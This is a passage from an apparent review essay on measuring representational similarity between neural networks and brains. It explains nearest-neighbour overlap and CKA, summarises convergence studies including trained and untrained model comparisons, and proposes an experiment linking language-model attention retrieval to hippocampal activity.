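similarity = average over items i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) is the set of the k items closest to item i in network A, N_B(i) is the corresponding set in network B, and the formula counts the items in both. Suppose k is 3 and the nearest neighbours of "funeral" are "burial", "grief" and "church" in one network and "burial", "grief" and "wedding" in the other. The similarity for that item is 2/3. With 1,000 items and k set to 10, two unrelated networks would score about 1% by chance.

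This measure is directly relevant to associative memory. If two systems stored the same items and, given the same cue, both retrieved the nearest ones, the measure would give the share of retrieved items they had in common. It doesn't show that either system retrieves nearest neighbours.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks had more similar internal representations. They also gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the similarities among its representations of the captions matched those among the vision models' representations of the pictures. A network trained only on images can't have learned how writers remember things, so this kind of convergence points to the world that images and text both describe as the cause,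 rather than to traces of human memory in text.

Huh and colleagues briefly suggest that brains may converge on the same representations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment (2025)* predicts that if brains share the ideal representation, greater size, skill and training should each make a model match the brain better. The reanalysis by Hadidi and colleagues found no improvement in the match from skill at predicting words, but other recordings support the prediction more.

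High similarity can also have uninteresting causes. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that confounds in the images can produce high similarity scores for two systems that classify objects in quite different ways. If all the animals in a set of pictures appear on grass, a system that recognises animals and one that recognises grass will group the pictures the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* raises the worry that some of the reported convergence may be chance correlation, which becomes more common as the number of possible correlations grows.

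### Networks that have learned nothing

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that trained language models were less alike than untrained ones, the opposite of what we would expect if learning makes models converge. They compared 14 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science and common sense, then repeated the comparison with untrained versions of the same networks.

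Their main measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, it makes a table of how similar every pair of problems is, then compares the tables:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of problems i and j in one network, Lᵢⱼ is their similarity in the other, and the sums cover all pairs of problems. The researchers first subtract the average vector from each network's activity. A score of 1 means the two networks' similarity tables are the same apart from scale, and 0 means they have nothing in common.

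| Measure | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang conclude that transformers start out alike because they share a design, and that they diverge during training as each develops its own way of processing input. At the least, this means a CKA of 0.6 or even 0.8 between two trained models isn't evidence that they learned the same thing. Researchers need to report the scores of untrained networks on the same material.

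The finding is still compatible with the idea that training produces convergence. Untrained networks may agree about shallow properties of the problems, such as length and shared words, because a random network still tends to give similar inputs similar vectors. That would match what Feghhi and colleagues found in the untrained GPT2-XL. If trained models instead organise the problems by meaning, they could agree less overall, but their agreement would be more informative. They also still share 43.5% of their nearest neighbours, compared with less than 1% by chance.

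The similarity also depends on which layers are compared. In the middle layers, the trained models reached a CKA of 0.944, higher than untrained models. In another part of the study, similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a model's activity begins to indicate whether its answer will be right, and 0.274 in the layers after that. So trained models seem to encode a problem in similar ways and diverge as they work towards an answer. The later layers matter at least as much as the earlier ones for judging whether mechanisms are shared.

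All 14 models were transformers, so we can't tell from the study how much of the starting similarity comes from the architecture and how much from giving every network the same problems. Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, compared 43 models, including recurrent and state-space networks as well as transformers. They measured which grammatical features made sentences lie far apart in each model, rather than comparing vectors directly. If sentences in different tenses are far apart, for example, tense has a large effect on how that model represents sentences.

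The models' profiles depended most on release date and model family, and little on whether the model was a transformer. This is evidence against architecture as the main cause of similarity between trained models, at least for grammar. It doesn't establish that data is the cause, because models released around the same time tend to share training methods and design details as well as sources of text.

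### What these methods could show about retrieval

Yang and colleagues found that BERT's vectors predicted activity in the amygdala, which is important for emotion, and in the hippocampus, which in one theory stores keys to memories held elsewhere. But BERT processed only one sentence at a time. When the story returned to a character from an earlier chapter, a listener could remember that chapter, but BERT had no access to it. Whatever its vectors had in common with the hippocampus didn't come from looking up earlier events in the story. The experts in the study by Sourati and colleagues had even less context, usually ten words, and none of the six domains was memory.

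A test of retrieval would need a story with lines that depend on something much earlier, such as a character who falls silent at the sight of a red coat because her sister was wearing one when she died. Researchers could record listeners' hippocampal activity at those lines and compare it with a language model's activity in three conditions: when the model sees only the current sentence, when it sees the whole story, and when it sees the whole story but has the attention heads that look up earlier passages disabled. What retrieval adds to the prediction is:

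R²(simple features + current sentence + whole story) − R²(simple features + current sentence)

R² is the share of variation that the features predict in parts of the recording held out for testing. The simple features should include position in the story, rate of speech, surprisal and static word embeddings, since these explained much of the earlier scores. If the whole story improved the prediction in the hippocampus at these lines, and disabling the lookup heads removed the improvement while disabling random heads did not, the heads would be retrieving information that the hippocampus also carries. Electrodes, which surgeons sometimes implant in the hippocampus of people with epilepsy, would be better than fMRI for this, because recalling something can take less time than a single scan.

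Researchers could also test whether the model and the listener retrieve the same passage. The model's attention weights show how strongly it draws on each earlier passage. The equivalent for the listener would be how closely brain activity when the red coat is mentioned resembles activity during each earlier passage. If both measures ranked the earlier passages similarly across many such lines, even after controlling for shared words and the time since each passage, the model and the brain would be selecting similar memories. Adding passages with the same subject but a different mood would show whether emotional tone affects the selection in both.

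Even if the model and the listener retrieve the same passages, they might do so by different methods. Researchers could investigate this by including a growing number of similar passages in the story, such as several scenes with a red coat. Attention divides its weight among them according to a known formula, so researchers could predict how quickly each passage's share should fall and check whether its trace in the listener's brain activity weakens at the same rate.
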